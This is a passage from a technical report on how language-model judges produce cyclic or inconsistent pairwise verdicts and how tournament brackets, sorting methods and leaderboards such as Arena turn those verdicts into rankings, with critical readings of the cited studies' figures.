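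### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

Later studies found cycles in other judges, but their rates are hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It leaves out triples in which one answer has already beaten both others, since the third verdict could not complete a cycle. This makes the rates higher than they would be as shares of all triples. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles a pervasive problem for language-model judges. That is fair if "pervasive" means that cycles appear in most studies, but they usually involve a small minority of triples.

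Pokharel and colleagues measured cycles in decisions where the ranking could determine who gets help. They used records of people seeking homeless services in St. Louis and of patients arriving at a Boston emergency department. The judges were three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each judge compared two households and chose the more vulnerable one, or compared two patients and chose the one to treat first. Some answers gave one decision and then reasons for the other, so the researchers used a language model to extract the final choice from each answer.

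Comparing every pair would have been too expensive, so the researchers compared a random 40% of the pairs and turned the verdicts into a ranking. They then repeated this with a new random sample and measured the agreement between the two rankings by *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

| Task | Judge | ζ | Cyclic triples | τ between runs |
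|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | Llama | 0.87 | 3.3% | 0.880 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.82 | 4.6% | 0.885 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 | 5.2% | 0.930 |
| 561 young people | Llama | 0.92 | 2.1% | 0.923 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.85 | 3.7% | 0.887 |
| | Qwen | 0.84 | 4.0% | 0.925 |
| 500 patients | Llama | 0.90 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.84 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| | Qwen | 0.82 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

Qwen contradicted itself most often in all three tasks, yet its rankings of families changed least between runs. Neither kind of consistency guarantees the other. A judge that picked a random ranking at the start of each run and followed it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. A judge could also give the same contradictory verdicts in every run.

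Pokharel and colleagues conclude that no judge was best on both measures. The results for families support this better than those for the other tasks, because the judges' τ values for the patients differ by only 0.002, and Qwen and Llama have almost the same τ for young people. Each τ also comes from a single pair of runs. Still, Llama was not clearly more stable, despite its much lower cycle rate.

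Because the two runs compared different pairs, a low τ is partly an agenda effect. For the 698 families, a τ of 0.88 means that the two runs order more than 14,000 pairs differently. Both runs used the same instructions and records, and the researchers set the judges to answer with little randomness, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the change of pairs. More comparisons can reduce this disagreement. In the researchers' simulations with Bradley–Terry judges and a ζ of 0.5, the τ between two full round robins was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100 items, because each item in the longer list had more comparisons.

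Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same in random subsets of different sizes. The expected share would stay the same whatever caused the cycles, including Bradley–Terry noise, because the subsets came from one fixed population and a random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole population. Pokharel and colleagues take the result as evidence against Bradley–Terry noise because the share falls toward zero in their version of the model as items are added. Unlike the experiment, that version places items evenly on a scale and extends the scale to add more, so most triples contain items that are far apart.

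Because the share is constant, an agency can estimate how often the judge would contradict itself on the full list by comparing all 435 pairs among 30 random cases. If the rate is high, comparing more pairs will not make the judge's verdicts consistent. If the rate is low but two trial rankings disagree, the agency probably needs more comparisons.

### Can one noisy ranking explain the verdicts?

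Chawla and colleagues tested whether a judge's contradictions could be noise around one ranking. They used seven open models and four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, which had right answers, the models chose the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier joke or which of two people a runaway car should kill. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. Random letters labelled the two options.

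The researchers ranked the items by Borda score and measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all triples. Some shortfall would occur by chance even if all the verdicts were based on one ranking. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning rises with its lead in Borda score, then simulated 1,000 sets of verdicts from it. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than chance could explain.

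In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking, however noisy, can produce this pattern.

The result also held for each wording and each order analyzed separately, although some departures were tiny. The typical excess over chance was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With enough repetitions, a statistical test can detect a departure too small to affect any practical ranking.

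Newer models were often more consistent. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, including 3.3 points compared with 8.6 on the moral dilemmas. Qwen 3.6 did far better than Qwen 2.5 14B on city populations but worse on the moral dilemmas, with an excess of 8.6 points compared with 3.9. The newer models are also larger, which may explain some of the improvement. These tests kept the two items in a fixed order, so position bias may have inflated the figures. None of the experiments in this section tested the strongest closed models of late 2026.

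Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings. For each comparison, it draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, and answers according to that ranking, with some noise. The three-voter example worked the same way when a randomly drawn voter decided each pair.

They fitted this model with up to five rankings and tested it on pairs left out of the fit. It usually predicted the results at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The fitted rankings suggest two sources of inconsistency. On moral dilemmas, human answers split into a main group that protected children and pregnant women and a smaller one that protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4's answers followed one ranking, which resembled that of the main human group. On city populations, the inconsistency looks more like confusion about particular facts. Denver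 is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple.

However, multiple rankings do not account for all the inconsistency. For Gemma 4, the fit found only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet the test rejected a single ranking on those tasks too. Some other fits came close to using all five rankings, and the method became less reliable with five rankings in trials on artificial data.

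Other models can also fail the test. Under Tversky's elimination by aspects, a single buyer with fixed weights can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If the first Accord's trim in the earlier car example has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the buyer prefers the first Accord to the second 67% of the time, because they differ only in trim. The second Accord beats the Buick 50% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires the first to beat the Buick at least 67% of the time. It does so only 52% of the time. The people in the moral dilemmas also share some traits and differ in others, so a model that compares them trait by trait could fail the test in the same way. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from noise shared by similar items.

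### Comparing the explanations

The four possible causes of cycles in a judge's verdicts lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers repeat the comparisons or average over both orders.

| Cause | Many repetitions in a fixed order | Many repetitions, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | Cycles disappear | Cycles disappear |
| Position bias | Cycles can remain | Cycles disappear if the bias is the same for every pair |
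| Several criteria | Cycles can remain | Cycles can remain |
| Several rankings | Cycles can remain | Cycles can remain |

Position bias causes cycles most easily when answers are nearly equal. Suppose a judge always picks the first of two such answers. If a program shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle. If it shows every pair in alphabetical order, the same judge appears to rank the answers consistently as A, B, C. If the order within each pair is random, one triple in four is cyclic on average.

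In Xu and colleagues' trio of close models, swapping the order of the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference on 217 instructions. Counting ties, it was inconsistent on one of those, compared with 67 of the other 588. This does not prove that position bias caused those 67 inconsistencies, because close answers make both order effects and cycles more likely. A better test is to remove the bias by averaging over both orders instead of choosing one at random. This reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio, though part of that reduction may come from averaging more calls. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the measured inconsistency, presumably because it created so many ties.

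Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot be the only cause of inconsistency, since some remains on instructions where the order made no difference. In the close trio, this argument rests on a single instruction. Chawla and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They showed each pair equally often in both orders, so a constant advantage for the first position would cancel out, and they still found more inconsistency than one noisy ranking allows.

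The evidence that cycles arise from judging on several criteria is less direct. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give an example in which one answer is the most rigorous, another the richest in detail and a third the most vivid. A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria can then produce a cycle, like the flat-hunter in the first section. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which did not involve a language-model judge, shows that real measurements of language models can conflict in this way. It compared models by majority vote among three measures at a time, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 school and professional subjects. But it searched every combination of three from a list of six measures and needed only one cycle per subject, so the result shows that such cycles are easy to find but doesn't establish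 that they are common.

If unstated criteria caused most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions, explicit criteria might reduce them. Xu and colleagues gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. On the close trio, the number of inconsistent instructions fell only from 68 to 64, and strict cycles stayed at 23. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the checklists itself, and they may have been too general to distinguish similar answers.

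Win rates can sometimes distinguish a judge that combines several criteria from one that switches between several rankings. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so however a judge mixes its rankings, the three win rates around the cycle add up to at most 200%, or 67% each on average. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 80% of the time, no mixture of rankings could explain it. A judge that always takes the majority of three criteria could produce rates of 100%.

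The likely cause of cycles also affects how to deal with them. If the judge draws a new ranking for each comparison, repeating the comparisons only makes the cycle easier to see. Making the judge keep the same ranking throughout a run, if possible, would produce consistent verdicts, but different runs could then choose different winners.

### Written reasoning

When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before deciding between answers in the close trio, the order of the answers mattered less, but cycles became more common.

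| Instructions (of 805) | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order never changes the preference | 217 | 301 |
| Inconsistent, ties counted | 68 | 153 |
| Strict cycles | 23 | 47 |

Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested several judges on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 69% of the time when it wrote a short explanation and 59% when it didn't. The larger GPT-4o scored 88% with an explanation and 90% without one.

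Reasoning may cause the extra cycles by making verdicts more extreme. A judge might give one answer a 55% chance of being better, then become almost certain after writing an argument for it. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the spread of verdicts in every test where they measured it. On RewardBench, the spread in GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slight preferences contain useful information about close answers, and averaging a few extreme verdicts recovers less of it.

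This may also explain why the two studies' findings on position bias seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning made reversals less frequent, while Wang and colleagues found that it made severe position bias more frequent. Both can be true if, with reasoning, a judge changes its preference less often but, when it does, moves from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

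The gains in accuracy and the extra cycles come from different judges and tests, so the studies do not show any one judge becoming both more accurate and less consistent. The studies also used models from 2023 and 2024 that wrote explanations when asked. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

### Training on verdicts without cycles

Developers often train a small judge to imitate the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may then learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering the training data. The larger judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which compared pairs of answers from 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the researchers recorded a tie.

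They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which every answer can reach every other through a chain of wins or ties. Within each group, they ranked the answers by total wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. Because every pair of answers is compared in these data, ranking by wins is close to ranking by Borda score. The filter therefore trains the small judge to follow the Borda ranking wherever the teacher's verdicts contradict each other.

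Yu and colleagues measure inconsistency by the share of answers that belong to such groups, which was 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. This share can be high even when a judge is mostly consistent, because the tests compared seven answers at a time and one odd verdict can put all seven in a group. If a judge follows a perfect ranking except that the last answer beats the first, the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A tie between the first and last answers also raises the measure to 100%, although it creates no cycles.

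The measure is still useful for comparing judges under the same conditions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on data from each of five collections of questions and tested it on new answers to questions from the same collection. The averages below are over the five collections.

| Training data | Answers in inconsistent groups |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| All of the teacher's verdicts | 60% |
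| A random 80% of the verdicts | 60% |
| The verdicts left after filtering | 47% |

Removing a similar number of verdicts at random made no difference, so the improvement came from which verdicts the researchers removed. The improvement also held on other questions. When they tested every trained model on all five collections, filtering reduced the average from 64% to 50%.

Agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The human test had only about 650 questions, so the gain could easily be chance. Filtering made the small judge more consistent than its teacher, but the teacher still agreed with people slightly more often, at 68.9%.

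## Experiments that keep the judge and change the bracket

A judge's noise and contradictions make agenda effects possible, but we cannot tell from them how large the effects are. To test this directly, researchers keep the options and the judge the same and change only the order, the bracket or the sorting method. Most who have done so were proposing a new ranking method and compared a few plans along the way, so the tests are often small.

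### Five plans for ranking eight attempts

*ArenaRL*, by researchers at Alibaba, uses rankings to train a language model. The model makes several attempts at the same request, such as planning a weekend trip. A judge compares the attempts, and training makes the high-ranked ones more likely. The researchers chose comparisons because a judge that scored attempts one at a time gave the good ones almost equal scores, with differences about as large as the noise in its scoring.

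In each comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reads two attempts in both orders and scores each attempt both times. The attempt with the higher total wins. The researchers tried five plans for groups of eight.

| Plan | How it works | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | One attempt, generated without random choices, meets each of the others | 7 |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet over three rounds | 12 |
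| Double elimination | An attempt is out after two losses; the draw is random | 14 |
| Seeded knockout | The anchor plan sets the seeds for a knockout | 7 + 7 |
| Round robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 |

*ArenaRL* lists the number of comparisons in the Swiss system as N log N, but three rounds of four matches make only 12 comparisons, fewer than either elimination format uses. In the seeded knockout, four attempts lose in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. The judge's scores then determine the order of attempts that lost in the same round.

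The next step turns ranks into rewards. With the best attempt ranked 0 and the worst ranked 7, the reward is 1 − rank/7. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.33. This gives values from +1.53 for the best attempt to −1.53 for the worst, in steps of 0.44. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

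Every group produces the same eight values, whether the attempts are nearly equal or far apart. The plan only affects which attempt gets which value. For example, if the two best attempts meet in the first round of a knockout, the loser can finish no higher than fifth. Its value then falls from +1.09 to −0.22 or less, and training makes the model less likely to repeat its second-best attempt.

### What the training results show

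The researchers trained the same eight-billion-parameter model under each plan and tested it on 250 travel requests, 50 for each of five tasks. Two judges compared its answers with reference answers from strong closed models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons it won, excluding ties. The last two columns separate one task, searching for nearby places, from the other four.

| Plan used in training | All five tasks | Search task | Average of the other four |
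|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

*ArenaRL* concludes that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as the round robin with half as many comparisons. The averages support this, but the differences between plans come almost entirely from the search task. On the other four tasks combined, the five plans are within 1.5 points of one another, and the seeded knockout is last.

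With 50 requests, a win rate on a single task has a standard error of about seven points. The 29-point gap between the anchor plan and the seeded knockout on the search task is too large to be explained by the choice of requests. But *ArenaRL* reports only one result per plan, without error bars, and two training runs under the same plan can also give different results. The overall 0.4-point gap between the seeded knockout and the round robin is far too small to rank them.

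The results also cannot separate the effect of seeding from the effect of the format, because double elimination had a random draw while the knockout had seeds. *ArenaRL* includes neither a knockout with a random draw nor double elimination with seeds. The anchor plan and the seeded knockout begin with the same seven comparisons, so the 4.7-point difference between them measures what the bracket adds to the seeding. *ArenaRL* attributes the weaker result of double elimination to early meetings between strong attempts. That explanation is plausible given the theory of seeding, but the experiment did not test it.

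Increasing the number of attempts had a larger effect than changing the plan. With the seeded knockout, the average win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two attempts to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded knockout among 16 takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin among eight, which reached 32.9%. A plan that uses fewer comparisons can therefore be worthwhile because it leaves room for more attempts, although generating them also takes computing time.

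Every plan did much better than the 16.4% and 17.2% reached by two standard training methods, in which the judge scored answers one at a time. This comparison is also confounded, because the judge saw only the final answers under the standard methods but also saw the reasoning and searches under *ArenaRL*. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final test, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly. Human and language-model verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time.

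### Merging groups of documents

Search engines often find candidate documents with a method that takes little compute, then have a language model reorder them. *BracketRank* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does the reordering with a tournament between groups of documents. A keyword search returns 100 documents, which the program splits, in search order, into five groups of 20. GPT-4 ranks the documents within each group. The top half of each group enters one bracket and the bottom half enters another. In each match, GPT-4 ranks the documents of two groups together, and the top half of the merged list advances.

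Each match is a ranking of about 20 documents, not a comparison of two. The researchers scored the results with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. NDCG@10 covers the first ten places and is 100 for a perfect order.

| Format | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 79.1 | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Double elimination | 80.6 | 77.5 | 73.4 |
| Round robin | – | – | 66.5 |

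Abdallah and colleagues chose single elimination because it had the best average over the three measures, 77.4, but double elimination averaged 77.2. This difference is too small to show which format is better. The test set has only 43 queries, so replacing a worthless first document with a perfect one for a single query would add 2.3 points to NDCG@1.

The round robin did clearly worse, which Abdallah and colleagues attribute to noise from the extra comparisons. Extra comparisons should reduce noise if the program combines them well, so the rule for combining them is a likelier cause. Their round robin orders the documents partly by the win–loss records of whole groups, so a good document in a weak group may rank too low because of its group's losses. In the knockout, the ten best documents of a merged list advance, whichever group they came from.

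Changing the group size while keeping the same judge and documents shows that a bracket can affect one part of a ranking without affecting another.

| Largest group | Documents left after the final | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| 15 | 7 or 8 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 77.9 | 75.1 |

With groups of ten, only five documents survive the final, so the program fills places six to ten with documents that lost earlier. This probably explains why NDCG@10 is so low while NDCG@5 is as good as with larger groups. A developer who needs five documents could use any of the three sizes, but one who needs ten should make sure that ten survive.

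### Sorting with a pairwise judge

Ordinary sorting programs compare two items at a time, so a language model can judge each pair. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) tested three plans on lists of 100 documents. The judge was given each pair in both orders, and the program recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

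The first plan compares all 4,950 pairs and ranks the documents by wins, counting a tie as half a win. The second is *heap sort*, which arranges the documents in a tree so that each one ranks above the two below it. It then repeatedly removes the document at the top and repairs the tree.

The third plan, the *sliding window*, starts at the bottom of the list and compares each document with the one above it. If the judge prefers the lower document, the two swap places. One pass brings a winner to the top. Ten passes, which are the first ten of a *bubble sort*, fill the first ten places with at most 990 comparisons.

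A single pass of the sliding window follows the linear plan: the document at the bottom of the search results enters first and the one at the top enters last. If the judge decided every pair by tossing a coin, the document originally ranked first would finish first half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth.

Ties also favor the starting order, because the program swaps two documents only when the judge clearly prefers the lower one. If the judge always chose the document that came first in the prompt, every pair would tie and the search results would stay in their original order. The same would happen in the all-pairs plan, because all the totals would be equal and Qin and colleagues break ties by the starting order.

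If the judge followed a single strict ranking, all three plans would produce the same first ten documents. Any difference between the plans' results therefore comes from ties or inconsistent verdicts. The table shows NDCG@10 for three of Google's open models on test sets from 2019 and 2020.

| Judge's size | All pairs | Heap sort | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 69.8 / 68.1 | 69.3 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 66.6 |
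| 11 billion | 69.9 / 69.9 | 67.8 / 67.8 | 67.0 / 67.4 |
| 20 billion | 72.4 / 70.7 | 71.9 / 69.4 | 72.7 / 70.5 |

Comparing all pairs did best in five of the six tests, but it never beat the worst plan by more than three points. The starting order scored 50.6 in 2019 and 48.0 in 2020, so using the judge under any plan added 16 to 23 points. The plan had a larger effect on the document ranked first. With the 11-billion-parameter judge in 2019, NDCG@1 was 72.1 for all pairs, 74.4 for heap sort and 64.7 for the sliding window.

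Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the sliding window may depend heavily on the starting order, but they found little sensitivity in their tests. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) found larger differences on other collections. It also tested *quicksort*, which picks one document, compares the others with it, and divides them into winners and losers. The next table gives NDCG@10 for one judge, with two runs of a randomized quicksort in the last column.

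| Collection | Starting order | Heap sort | Quicksort | Randomized quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 67.9 | 67.5 | 57.9 | 59.6, 61.1 |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 59.5 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.9, 75.5 |
| Touché (arguments) | 44.2 | 33.2 | 26.8 | 27.0, 25.6 |

On SciFact, heap sort and quicksort used similar numbers of comparisons per query (222 and 211), but their scores differed by almost ten points. One reason may be that quicksort depends heavily on single comparisons. If a relevant document wrongly loses to the document used to split the list, it drops to the lower part and stays there. In heap sort, a document that loses can rise again after the winner is removed.

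The two randomized runs differ by 1.5 points on SciFact, which is small compared with the gap between the two sorting methods. The runs used different batch sizes for the judge's comparisons, but batch size did not change the ordinary quicksort's score, so the difference most likely comes from the random choices.

On Touché, the search results scored 44.2 before reranking. Bubble sort, which changes less of the starting order, scored 44.7 with one judge and 42.8 with another, while heap sort scored 33.2 and 28.4. On TREC-COVID, where the judges improved the search results a great deal, heap sort did better, scoring 75.3 and 78.3 compared with 71.8 and 74.8 for bubble sort. Keeping more of the starting order can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether that order is better than the judge's.

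Bubble sort compares many pairs more than once. On SciFact, sorting with one judge took 806 comparisons per query, but storing and reusing verdicts cut the number of calls to the judge to 285 without changing the result. The number of comparisons in a plan can therefore overstate both how many calls it needs and how much evidence it collects.

### Agreement with a round robin

Many researchers test a plan that uses fewer comparisons than a round robin by checking how well its ranking matches the round robin's with the same judge. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEAL* for eight strong language models on each of four benchmarks where the models' ordinary scores were nearly tied. In their method, also called SEAL, a judge first ranks all eight outputs in one call, and this ranking seeds a knockout. After each round, another language model writes more detailed questions for the judge's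 checklist.

The experiment compared SEAL with a "flat" bracket that keeps the same checklist throughout. Both use seeds, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the checklist, not the effect of seeding. The table shows the rank correlation with the round robin, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Method | Calls per task | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (knowledge) | BFCL-v2 (tool use) |
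|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scores | 0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Judge scores each output alone | 8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Flat bracket | 8 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| SEAL | 11.9 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Round robin | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With eight models, swapping one pair of neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.98, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.95. SEAL's ranking therefore came very close to the round robin's on three of the four benchmarks, and it chose the same winner on all four. The flat bracket agreed with the round robin less than separate scoring did on three of the four, even though the bracket and the round robin both use comparisons.

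Chen, Wu and colleagues ran SEAL four times on HumanEval. The correlation between rankings from different runs averaged 0.97 and was never below 0.95. On that benchmark, SEAL's ranking differs from the round robin's about as much as two SEAL runs can differ from each other, so the gap between SEAL's 0.95 and the flat bracket's 0.93 means little. The gap on GSM8K is larger, but they did not repeat the full evaluation there.

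GSM8K also shows why agreement with a round robin doesn't establish correctness. Its arithmetic problems have right answers, yet the round robin's ranking was negatively correlated (−0.57) with the ranking by the benchmark's own scores. Those scores were close together, so they are a poor guide to which model is best. But the judge was evidently rewarding something besides correct final answers, such as clearer explanations. SEAL's correlation of 0.83 with the round robin shows that it reproduced this judge's preferences fairly well, but not whether those preferences were sound.

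If a judge always chose the longer answer, a knockout, a Swiss system and a round robin would all agree on the longest one, however bad it was. A round robin can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) checked a Swiss system against both a round robin and people. They ranked 150 mathematics problems by relevance to a given problem. The Swiss system took 1,500 comparisons over 20 rounds, while a round robin would take 11,175. On average, the two methods put about 700 pairs, or 6%, in opposite orders.

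Two of the researchers also judged a sample of 200 pairs by hand. The Swiss ranking matched their preferences almost as well as the round robin did, so by this measure the 6% difference did little harm. The measure is rough, because the two researchers agreed on only 75% of the 20 pairs they both judged.

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two plans for language models acting as counsellors. Each model held sessions with 100 simulated clients, and a judge compared the sessions. In a test with six models, each model took part in 600 comparisons under the Swiss system and 1,000 under the round robin. Since there were 100 clients and the judge saw each pair in both orders, each model must have faced three opponents under the Swiss system and five under the round robin. The final Bradley–Terry ratings did not differ significantly between the two plans.

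That result fits the theory of noisy brackets, because each match between two models used 200 comparisons, which made upsets unlikely. The models may also have been easy to tell apart, since overall win rates in the main tournament of 12 models ranged from 5% to 82%.

### Whether more comparisons help

The experiments seem to disagree about round robins. Comparing every pair was slightly better than the alternatives in *ArenaRL* and in most of Qin and colleagues' tests, but much worse in *BracketRank*. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers used the verdicts. *ArenaRL* and Qin and colleagues ranked each output by its own wins, while *BracketRank* also used the records of groups.

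The purpose of the ranking matters too. A knockout can find a good winner with few comparisons but gives little information about the order of the candidates that lose early. *WATERFALL* (2026), which uses a judge to select game-playing programs for further development, tested this by comparing the linear plan in random order, a Swiss system and a round robin on the same candidates and recordings of their play. It concludes that the champion's quality alone is not enough to evaluate a plan in such a system, which also keeps other high-ranked candidates.

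Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, tested the effect of extra comparisons within a single knockout. They paired answers at random, and the judge scored both answers in each match. An answer's final score was its average over all its matches. With three Llama models judging exam answers and translations, the final scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with experts' scores, compared with 0.41 when the judge scored each answer alone.

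With the largest judge, however, the knockout reduced the correlation for translations from 0.40 to 0.27. The baseline had no comparisons, so the overall improvement combines the effect of seeing a second answer with the effect of playing several rounds.

To separate the two, Sandan and colleagues compared the answers that lost in the first round with those that went further.

| Material | Correlation for first-round losers | Correlation for later rounds |
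|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Translations | 0.23 | 0.15 |

They conclude that repeated comparisons make exam scores more accurate and add noise to translation scores. But the answers that reached later rounds were the ones the judge preferred, so they differ from the other answers in more than the number of comparisons. If the good translations were all of similar quality, for example, their scores would correlate less with the experts' scores even if the extra comparisons did no harm. A fairer test would score the same answers after one match and again after several.

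### Redrawing the bracket

The most direct way to measure the effect of the draw is to run the same knockout several times with different random brackets. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) did this with five brackets per problem. A language model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics, chess or general knowledge problem. In each match, a smaller model compared two solutions on five aspects, such as logic and subject knowledge, and the solution that won more aspects advanced.

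Changing the bracket affected the overall score much less than changing the selection method did. Single elimination, double elimination and a Swiss system also gave similar results. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct solutions among the eight, so a correct solution could still win after another had lost. When a correct solution met an incorrect one, the judges chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time. Their verdicts on a single aspect were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples. These figures don't show how often the match results formed cycles, since a majority vote across five aspects can produce a cycle even when the verdicts on each aspect are transitive.

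The other studies provide less evidence about random draws. *ArenaRL*, BracketRank, *Knockout LLM Assessment* and PsychePass report one result for each plan. SEAL's repeated runs used seeds from the judge, so they measure the stability of the whole method. Only the randomized quicksort comes close to Guan and Du's test, and it had only two runs.

The overall score can also stay stable when effects on individual problems are large. Suppose two of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one 85% of the time.

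| Where the draw puts the two correct solutions | Chance that a correct solution wins |
|---|---|
| Against each other in the first round | 72% |
| In the same half, but in different first matches | 80% |
| In opposite halves | 86% |

The chance of choosing a correct solution averages 82% across all possible draws, but for any one problem the draw can shift it by up to 14 points. If only one solution is correct, its chance is always 61%, because it must win three matches under every draw. If a benchmark has hundreds of problems with independent draws, good and bad draws mostly cancel out, and a second set of draws gives nearly the same total score. Counting how often a new draw changes the chosen solution would reveal effects that don't show up in the total.

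Guan and Du got a much larger difference by keeping the knockout and changing what they asked the judge. On 150 competition problems with solutions by GPT-5.2, the five-aspect judge selected a correct solution 82.7% of the time. When they asked the same model five times which solution was better overall, the figure fell to 69.3%.

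## Evidence from public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rely on comparisons that visitors make while using a website, whereas researchers in the bracket experiments could ask the judge about any pair of answers. The best-studied leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. By 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

### How Arena collects and counts votes

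A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the visitor casts it before seeing the names.

Arena's software chooses the two models in each comparison, which the site calls a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a way of picking pairs that makes the ranking settle quickly. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives most public models about the same chance of appearing but shows new and leading ones more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and the other may be an unreleased model under a code name.

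Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together and converts the scores to the scale used in chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since July 2025 Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear.

Each score has a confidence interval. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the fourth- and fifth-place models are 1.3 points apart, and their intervals extend more than 6 points in each direction. Arena therefore also publishes a *rank spread*, the range of ranks consistent with the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The fourth-place model has one such model above it, so its best possible rank is second.

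### Elo ratings depend on the order of games

The first version of the leaderboard used Elo ratings, which change after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's chance of winning according to the ratings before the game. K is a constant, here 32.

Suppose A, B and C all start at 1,000, and each beats one of the others. If A beats B first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. C then beats A. C's predicted chance of winning was 47.7%, so C gains 16.7 points. Finally, B beats C. B's predicted chance was 45.3%, so B gains 17.5 points and takes first place.

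| Order of the same three results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats A, B beats C | 999.3 | 1,001.5 | 999.2 |
| B beats C, A beats B, C beats A | 999.2 | 999.3 | 1,001.5 |
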